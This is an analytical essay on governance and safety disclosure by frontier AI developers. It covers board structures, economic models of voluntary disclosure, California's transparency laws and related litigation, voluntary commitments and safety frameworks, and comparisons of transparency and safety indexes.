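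Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special share that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. It originally chose one of five directors. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had given the Trust's appointees a majority on the board. The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but the directors it elects can press for a change.

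The Trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. Under the arrangements in the prospectus, the Trust elects three of seven directors, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold just over half of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent. KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from this rule, and that the company is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust.

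Only the trustees can use the Trust's powers, and their visible effect has been on who sits on the board. Two directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, form the board's safety and risk committee. It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic has built or released any model differently because of the Trust.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its experience shows that a formal power may have little effect in a crisis. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back in five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

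The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. It controls the company through its right to appoint and remove directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that this control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. But in the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the explanation came from the company's head of safety systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was involved.

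OpenAI's structure has enforcers outside the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its charitable mission. Their review changed the structure. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It agreed to keep the nonprofit in control before the two officials let the restructuring go ahead. When California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026, however, it relied on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

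### The duties and the people to whom developers owe them

Directors, trustees and attorneys general can act only on what they learn, and the company's own staff are often the first to notice a problem. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An employee with valuable shares, or a contract that forbids criticism, has a strong reason to keep quiet. The argument from knowledge therefore also supports a duty to protect employees who report dangers.

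| Duty | Reason | To whom the developer owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Only the developer can test it throughout its development and without safeguards | Anyone the model could harm |
| Secure the model | A thief could remove the safeguards, and outsiders cannot guard the weights | The public, and the owners who paid for the model |
| Disclose risks and test results | People cannot accept or reject a risk they do not know about | The public and lawmakers; a regulator alone for details that would help an attacker |
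| Report incidents | Victims may need to protect themselves, and other developers' models may have the same fault | Those affected, regulators and other developers |
| Admit outside checks | The developer profits if people believe that its model is safe | Everyone who relies on its claims, including customers and insurers |
| Protect staff who speak up | Employees may be the only people who know that the company's account is wrong | The employees, and the public they would warn |

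## Would companies disclose enough without being required to?

If customers care about safety, a developer with a safe model has a commercial reason to prove it, even if no law requires it. A well-known result in economics implies that this reason could be enough. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, traces the result to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, all but the worst will do so, because rational buyers assume that sellers who stay silent have low quality. A disclosure law would then add expense without giving buyers any more information.

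### Five developers

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five developers sell models that score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100 for safety. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it, but cannot fake a higher one. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. They pay each developer $1 million for every point they expect its model to score.

If all five stay silent, customers expect the average and pay each developer $50 million. The developer with 90 can publish its results and get $90 million instead. The four that remain silent now average 40, so the developer with 70 gains $30 million by publishing. The average of the rest then falls to 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. Once it does, the average falls to 20, and the developer with 30 has a reason to publish too. That leaves only the developer with 10, and customers can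 infer its result even if it stays silent.

Now suppose that publishing costs $25 million, whether in staff time, lost secrets or lawsuits. The developer with 90 keeps $65 million if it publishes and gets $50 million if it doesn't. Once it has published, the developer with 70 keeps $45 million if it publishes too and gets $40 million if it doesn't. But the developer with 50 would keep only $25 million by publishing. If it stays silent, customers pay it and the two developers below it their average, $30 million each. So two developers publish, three stay silent, and customers overpay for the most dangerous model by $20 million.

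The outcome also depends on what customers are used to. If they already expected the developer with 50 to publish, they would take silence to mean an average of 20, and publishing would be worth $25 million to that developer. Disclosure can therefore continue at a cost that would have prevented it from starting.

### Four conditions that AI does not meet

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, and several fit frontier AI poorly. One is that disclosure costs nothing. Writing a report on a model is cheap compared with a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so if disclosure is expensive for a developer, most of the expense must come from what competitors, attackers and lawyers do with the report.

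Another assumption is that every seller knows its own quality. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is safer when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but each developer has only an even chance of having tested its model. The silent group now includes untested developers, whose quality averages 50, as well as those that tested and are hiding a 10 or a 30. The chance that a developer is untested is 0.5, and the chance that it is hiding one of the two bad scores is 0.2, so customers pay a silent developer about $41 million:

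(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 20) ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 41.

Customers for frontier models often cannot tell why a test result is missing. If a system card contains nothing about cyberattacks, the developer may have skipped the test or disliked the result. A developer that scores poorly therefore does better by not publishing the result.

Buyers must also understand the evidence and draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes none. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may keep believing their own hospital is above average even if it discloses nothing. Suppose half of the customers in the example assume that a silent developer is average and pay 50, while the other half work out that only the worst two are silent and pay 20. Silence then brings in $35 million on average, so the developer with 30 has no reason to publish.

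AI test results are hard even for specialists to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a good score might partly reflect questions the model had already seen. Developers may also be unsure how customers will react. A model that refuses many questions about chemistry might reassure a school but irritate a drug company. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how a company that doesn't know its audience's preferences may prefer to say nothing.

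Even customers who understand everything may not pay for safety that benefits other people. A bank wants a model that keeps account details private, but it has little commercial reason to pay more for one that gives strangers less help with a virus. Suppose customers value only a tenth of each model's safety quality because the rest benefits other people. The developer with a safety quality of 90 can then raise its price from $5 million to $9 million by publishing. If disclosure costs $6 million, that $4 million gain doesn't cover it, and all five developers stay silent. This is the most serious failure for frontier AI because the severe harms that safety frameworks cover would fall mostly on people who never bought the model.

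Developers may also share an interest in not disclosing risks. Dranove and Jin use this kind of shared interest to explain why every cigarette manufacturer was reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful. A developer that proves its model gives the least help with weapons also reminds customers that competitors' models, and perhaps its own, give some help.

### Two developers in a race

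Competition can make matters worse, because testing and reporting take time. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models in a market worth $10 billion in profit. If they release together, each gets half. A thorough developer spends $1 billion on testing and publishes the results. A hasty one skips most of the tests, says little and releases early, which wins it $8 billion of the market if its rival is thorough. Each hasty release also brings a risk of a scandal that would hurt the whole industry, at an average cost of $2 billion to each developer. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

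| | B is thorough | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is thorough | A 4, B 4 | A −1, B 6 |
| A is hasty | A 6, B −1 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by being hasty. The same is true of B, so both are hasty and earn $1 billion each, although they would earn $4 billion each if both were thorough. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Besides reducing the two companies' earnings, haste harms everyone outside them.

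The numbers are invented, and the dilemma depends on how much an early release is worth. If releasing early won less than $6 billion of the market, perhaps because customers distrusted a hasty developer, both companies would do better by being thorough. But customers would have difficulty noticing the haste when the developer discloses so little.

Repeated dealing can help. Suppose the two compete again with every generation of models, and A stays thorough until B is hasty, after which A is hasty for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next generation. B does best by staying thorough if

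4 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.4. If A discovers B's haste only after two generations, δ must be at least 0.63. Cooperation therefore depends on each company being able to see what the other has done, and disclosure makes that easier. It also depends on the companies caring about later rounds. A developer that expects one model to decide the market permanently has little reason to hold back.

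A rule that fined either developer more than $2 billion for haste would make thorough testing more profitable for each, whatever the other did. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so its penalties alone could not deter haste on this scale. A compulsory waiting period could work without any fine, because the developers would release at the same time however much they had tested. Against a thorough rival, a hasty developer would then earn $3 billion and a thorough one $4 billion.

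The two companies could agree on a waiting period themselves, but a court might see an agreement to delay release as an agreement to restrict supply. AI users are already suing the leading AI platforms over their collaboration (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The claims are unproven, but they will probably make lawyers wary of private agreements between rivals. A statute would carry less antitrust risk.

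### Trade secrets and California's training-data law

A developer may withhold information for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting to keep an unusually good source of training data to itself. The main legal test of this argument for secrecy concerns California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* requires any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

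An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators softened this requirement because they recognised that a developer's selection of data might itself be proprietary.

Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company says the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It also argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

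In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case proceeds. He criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On the free-speech claim, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech. A consumer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model's training included medical data. But according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, because later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

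At a hearing in November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law, although one of them asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Popular AI reports that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

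Other developers' disclosures weaken xAI's case against California's training data transparency law. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries of their training data, and neither summary names a specific dataset. OpenAI writes that its data includes "data that may be protected by copyright". *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that if California accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to give away valuable secrets. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's argument about timing is stronger, because the law covers models released since 2022, and their developers chose the data before they knew they would have to describe it.

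These summaries protect secrets by being vague, so an illustrator who reads OpenAI's cannot tell whether the company trained a model on her drawings. Redaction and confidential filing are a better compromise, because a developer can give a regulator the detail it withholds from competitors. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53 allows both, whereas AB 2013 requires publication.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could reach beyond training data and undermine SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. In a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), Columbia University's Knight Institute asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

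### Attackers and lawyers

A company has a stronger reason to withhold details that would help an attacker than to withhold trade secrets, because publishing those details would endanger the public as well as the company. But a developer might use this reason to justify more secrecy than it supports. A company can usually disclose safely that a model failed a test, and it can often describe a weakness safely once it has fixed it.

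Redaction and confidential filing work here too, but they weaken the market pressure in the five-developer example. Customers cannot reward a developer for good results or punish it for bad ones if only a regulator has read them. The regulator has to do that instead, so it needs the power to act on what it learns.

Disclosure can also be expensive in court, because a developer that names its training datasets may help copyright holders find grounds to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors brought three lawsuits over books allegedly pirated to train xAI's Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

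Safety reports carry a similar risk. If a company writes that its tests found a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, and then releases the model, the report may later prove that the company knew of the risk. Suppose instead that a company narrowly avoids an accident, and that reporting it would save other developers $200 million but expose the company to $30 million in legal costs, with no benefit to itself. Its lawyers will advise against reporting it.

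Limited immunity could change that advice. A court would not admit a company's report as evidence of fault, but anyone harmed could still sue and prove the same facts from other records, such as the company's logs. The protection would end if the report was late or false. Victims might still lose their best evidence, so immunity suits near misses better than accidents. It is a poor fit for copyright, because one use of a training-data summary is to help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work.

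### What makes companies disclose anyway

Developers publish a good deal that no law requires, and pressure from business customers seems to be one reason. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers. A corporate buyer can refuse to sign until it gets the documents it wants, and it can hire specialists to read them. But it will mostly ask about risks to itself, so this pressure may produce much more information about privacy than about risks to the public, such as pandemics.

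Reputation has a weaker effect on the largest developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be exceptionally open. They do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is poorest.

Staff can demand openness and can embarrass a company when they leave, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. They have the most influence while their skills are scarce. Large investors can ask for test results in private, but then nobody else sees them. Anthropic published its prospectus because it wanted to sell shares to the public, and American securities law requires a prospectus for that. Much of what outsiders now know about its finances therefore comes from mandatory disclosure.

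Companies may also disclose voluntarily in the hope of preventing a law, but only while a law seems likely. Dranove and Jin cite the argument that disclosure laws are hard to pass because the benefits are spread over millions of consumers while a few highly motivated sellers bear the costs. Public disasters often overcome that resistance, so companies probably feel the most pressure to disclose just after one. A broad victory for xAI would reduce that pressure, since companies have less reason to prevent laws that courts would strike down.

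### What a mandate can and cannot repair

A legal mandate can make developers disclose despite the cost, but it isn't always worthwhile. In the example with a cost of $25 million, forcing the three silent developers to publish would cost another $75 million. If nothing else changed, the added disclosure would only move money between developers. Dranove and Jin report that mandatory disclosure is socially excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. A mandate is worthwhile if it leads someone to act differently, for instance if a hospital avoids the model with 10 or the developer improves it.

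A law that requires companies to publish test results but not to run tests could backfire if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has tested. In the example based on Dye's work, a developer that tests gets $58.6 million on average, because it publishes a good score and hides a bad one. An untested developer gets $41.4 million, so testing is worth about $17 million. If the law made companies publish every result, a tested developer would average $50 million. Customers would know that a developer that published nothing had not tested, and would pay it $50 million too. Developers would earn nothing extra from testing, so those that had to pay for it would stop. Dranove and Jin similarly note that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to disclose all its findings. To avoid this, the law must require the tests as well as the results, which makes it partly a safety standard.

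Mandates are better suited to the competition problem because they bind rivals at the same time, so publishing results doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. A state law can also cover companies based elsewhere. California's AB 2013, for example, applies to any developer that offers its system to Californians. But it cannot bind a foreign developer that stays out of the California market, even if its model could cause harm in the state.

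Legislators can also require a standard format so buyers can compare models, but they cannot make anyone read the results. Developers may also concentrate on whatever they are required to measure. Some hospitals responded to public report cards by avoiding the sickest patients, according to Dranove and Jin. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on the required tests without making it safer in other ways.

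A disclosure mandate has the least effect when the harm falls on people who are not customers. The bank in the earlier example may still buy a cheap model after reading that it gives strangers dangerous help with a virus. Publication gives voters, courts and regulators the information they need to object, but the developer's incentives change only if those groups use it to make the company pay for the harm or to forbid the release.

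## What have the companies promised, and what have they disclosed?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Developers have also signed another set of promises at a summit in Seoul, written their own safety frameworks, and agreed to a new White House accord in September 2026. No agency has the job of enforcing these promises, so researchers have tried to check whether companies keep them, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

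### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to make their models safe before release, keep them secure, and earn the public's trust. Before each release, staff and outsiders would try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and check whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks or cause harm to society. The companies would share what they learned about such dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems like climate change and cancer.

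The July version of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced. The companies intended to keep the promises only until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so a developer might now argue that laws such as California's SB 53 have replaced some of the promises.

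Some of the promises are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them. The signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of their products, but the text does not specify what that requires. The White House created no system for monitoring the companies, and only the promise on public reporting required them to publish anything.

### What the companies could show for them

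*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording in the promises caused many of the disagreements.

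OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent, but scores differed widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Questions | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every kind of risk in the promise |
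| Share information about risks | 4 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government institute access to their models |
| Protect unreleased weights | 3 | Eleven companies scored zero; the average was 17 per cent |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Eight companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Fourteen companies got full marks, but eight of them make no such models |
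| Report publicly on models | 7 | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Study and reduce harms to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Apply AI to major problems and educate people about it | 3 | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |

### When silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on a question if it had published inadequate evidence or none. This is fair for the seven questions on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. A developer that does not describe its model's limitations, for example, has broken that promise. For the other 23 questions, a zero may just mean that outsiders cannot tell what the company did.

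On weight security, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points across three questions. But a company may guard its weights well and still score poorly because it keeps its security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. Meta, one of the eleven companies that scored zero, had already published the weights of its flagship model, so those weights didn't need protection from theft.

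Security only partly excuses the lack of disclosure, though. For each of the three questions, at least one company earned the point. Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments for their research. If these companies could disclose that much without helping thieves, others probably could too.

A company's silence is stronger evidence about rewards for reporting flaws than about some other practices. Researchers cannot respond to an offer they have not heard about, so a company that has not announced a reward probably does not offer one.

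The method can also overstate what companies did, so the scores are not a reliable minimum. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government-sponsored consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether its members shared anything about risks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

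Differences in documentation alone could produce large gaps in the scores. Suppose two companies each do 24 of the 30 things they promised. If one documents all 24 and the other documents 12, they score 80 and 40 per cent. That 40-point gap is slightly larger than the actual gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and the other signatories. The six members averaged 74 per cent and the rest about 40. The members may have done more, but they are also large companies with the resources to write more reports, and the Forum publishes guidance partly to help them meet their commitments.

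The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway, and it had a commercial reason to describe what they can do. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific about severe risks. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to hold themselves accountable internally and to tell the public how they were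 carrying out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

The signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Each company would set its own thresholds, so one could accept a risk that another considered intolerable.

Unlike most of the White House promises, the promise to publish a framework is easy to check. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in 2025. By then the commitments had 20 signatories, so at least eight had not published one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, two years after they signed.

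The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked outside experts to grade the frameworks as part of its index. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B minus. The reviewers' main complaint was that companies seldom state their thresholds in numbers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. A numerical threshold might be met when novices using the model complete a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. An outsider with the trial results could then tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, whereas the company itself decides what counts as "meaningful".

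The reviewers also found that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its safety decisions. Google DeepMind's framework does not make clear who makes the final decision, and xAI's names no one. These weaknesses matter more now that SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, because a regulator will struggle to prove that a company broke a vague rule.

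### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

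The argument for this change is based on competition. In the earlier example of two developers in a race, the original pledge commits one of them to test thoroughly even if its rival tests hastily. The careful developer then loses $1 billion, and most customers use the hastily tested model.

The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But their support depends on several well-funded companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping together on identical terms that everyone can verify. None of the three companies offered to pause first, and their proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

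The institute's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost", and one argued that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also criticised OpenAI for leaving room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. If every developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, the least careful developer can set the standard for all.

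The critics are right that the original pledge was most useful when Anthropic had the most to lose by stopping while others continued, and the new condition removes the promise in just those circumstances. A conditional promise can still work if the developers start by being careful, as in the repeated version of the race. But neither will slow down if each waits for the other to do so first.

Anthropic could reply that a pledge it would have broken under pressure was never worth much, and that rewriting the policy openly was better than ignoring it. That is a reasonable defence of the company's honesty, but it also supports the critics' view that a company cannot bind itself with a document it can rewrite. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024, contain no exception for companies without a lead over their competitors, so Anthropic now seems to promise less in its own policy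 than it did in those commitments.

Version 3.0 in effect removed part of Anthropic's most important duty to act, but it also added duties to disclose. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for including outside reviews of these reports.

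### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and each company is to have an internal team for the work. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not require companies to publish their audits.

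Unlike the 2023 promises, the accord provides for an outside auditor to check the company. Directors who read a critical audit may act on it, which could improve how companies behave. But the public may not learn what the auditor found. If audits remained private, researchers using Wang and colleagues' method would have to give the same score to a company with an excellent audit and a company with a terrible one.

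### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and its flagship model. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

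Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. Wan and colleagues wrote the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each answer, and the companies could then reply or disclose more. The replies raised scores by nearly ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part.

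The average score was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, and 58 in the second, in May 2024. Much of that improvement came from a change in method that had companies submit their own reports and let them include information they had not published before. In December 2025, the average fell to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, both scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index scored between 31 and 46.

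A frontier developer may find it harder to be as open as IBM, because a company with a cheaper and less capable model has fewer secrets that competitors or attackers would want. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, whereas the frontier training run in the earlier example cost about $700 million. Still, IBM answered every question about data and computing power, including several on which no other company disclosed anything.

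Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published tests of their model's capabilities at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of its risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards work, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat those tests.

### Why did the average fall?

About two-thirds of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 came from a change in which companies took part, rather than from any company becoming less open. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of roughly six points. The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by another eight or nine points. The remaining two or three points came from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

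Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues also changed most of the questions. In the 2025 edition, 55 questions were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by stating that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

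Some companies' scores also changed greatly, in both directions, which the average does not show. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. The other seven companies' scores fell by about 14 points on average, with the largest falls at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its fall.

The particular facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), but it gave no figure for its next model. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider and published less about how it enforces its rules for users. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 reports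 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

Some of these cases are more serious than others. Most people in the industry already knew that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI hid little by not disclosing it. Outsiders lose much more information when a company doesn't publish a technical report. Companies also became less willing to answer questions. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces the index.

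### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge how safely companies behave as well as how much they publish. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used company documents, news reports, outside tests of the models, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

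Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ to F. They included Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Oxford AI governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

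Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C plus. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none got more than a D plus in that area.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, though it is impossible to know how many because reviewers choose their own weights.

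The index's main advantage is its use of evidence that companies did not choose to publish. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms partly because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. They found Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable on paper, but also found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. A study limited to Meta's own documents would probably have missed that enforcement.

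### How much the scores reveal about conduct

A company can do well in one study and badly in another. The fourth column of the table below shows each company's points on the transparency index's ten questions about a model's risks and safeguards.

| Company | White House promises (2024 evidence) | Transparency index (2025), out of 100 | Risk and safeguard questions, out of 10 | AI Safety Index (2026), out of 4.3 |
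|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 7 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 7 | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | 5 | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | 9 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 32 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | 1 | 0.33 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 0 | 0.65 |

OpenAI came first in the White House study but seventh of 13 in the transparency index, mainly because it discloses little about how it builds its models. It earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, but seven of the ten for risks and safeguards. The inputs score is more relevant to concerns about copyright or energy use, and the risks score to concerns about biological weapons. Google scored higher than OpenAI overall in the index but earned fewer than half as many points for risks and safeguards.

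When a company has promised to publish something, whether it does so is a matter of conduct as well as disclosure. Mistral had not published a framework two years after Seoul, which breaks its promise however carefully its engineers work. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is also a fact about conduct, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The sexual images that people made with Grok are further evidence about conduct, since they show that the safeguards failed in use.

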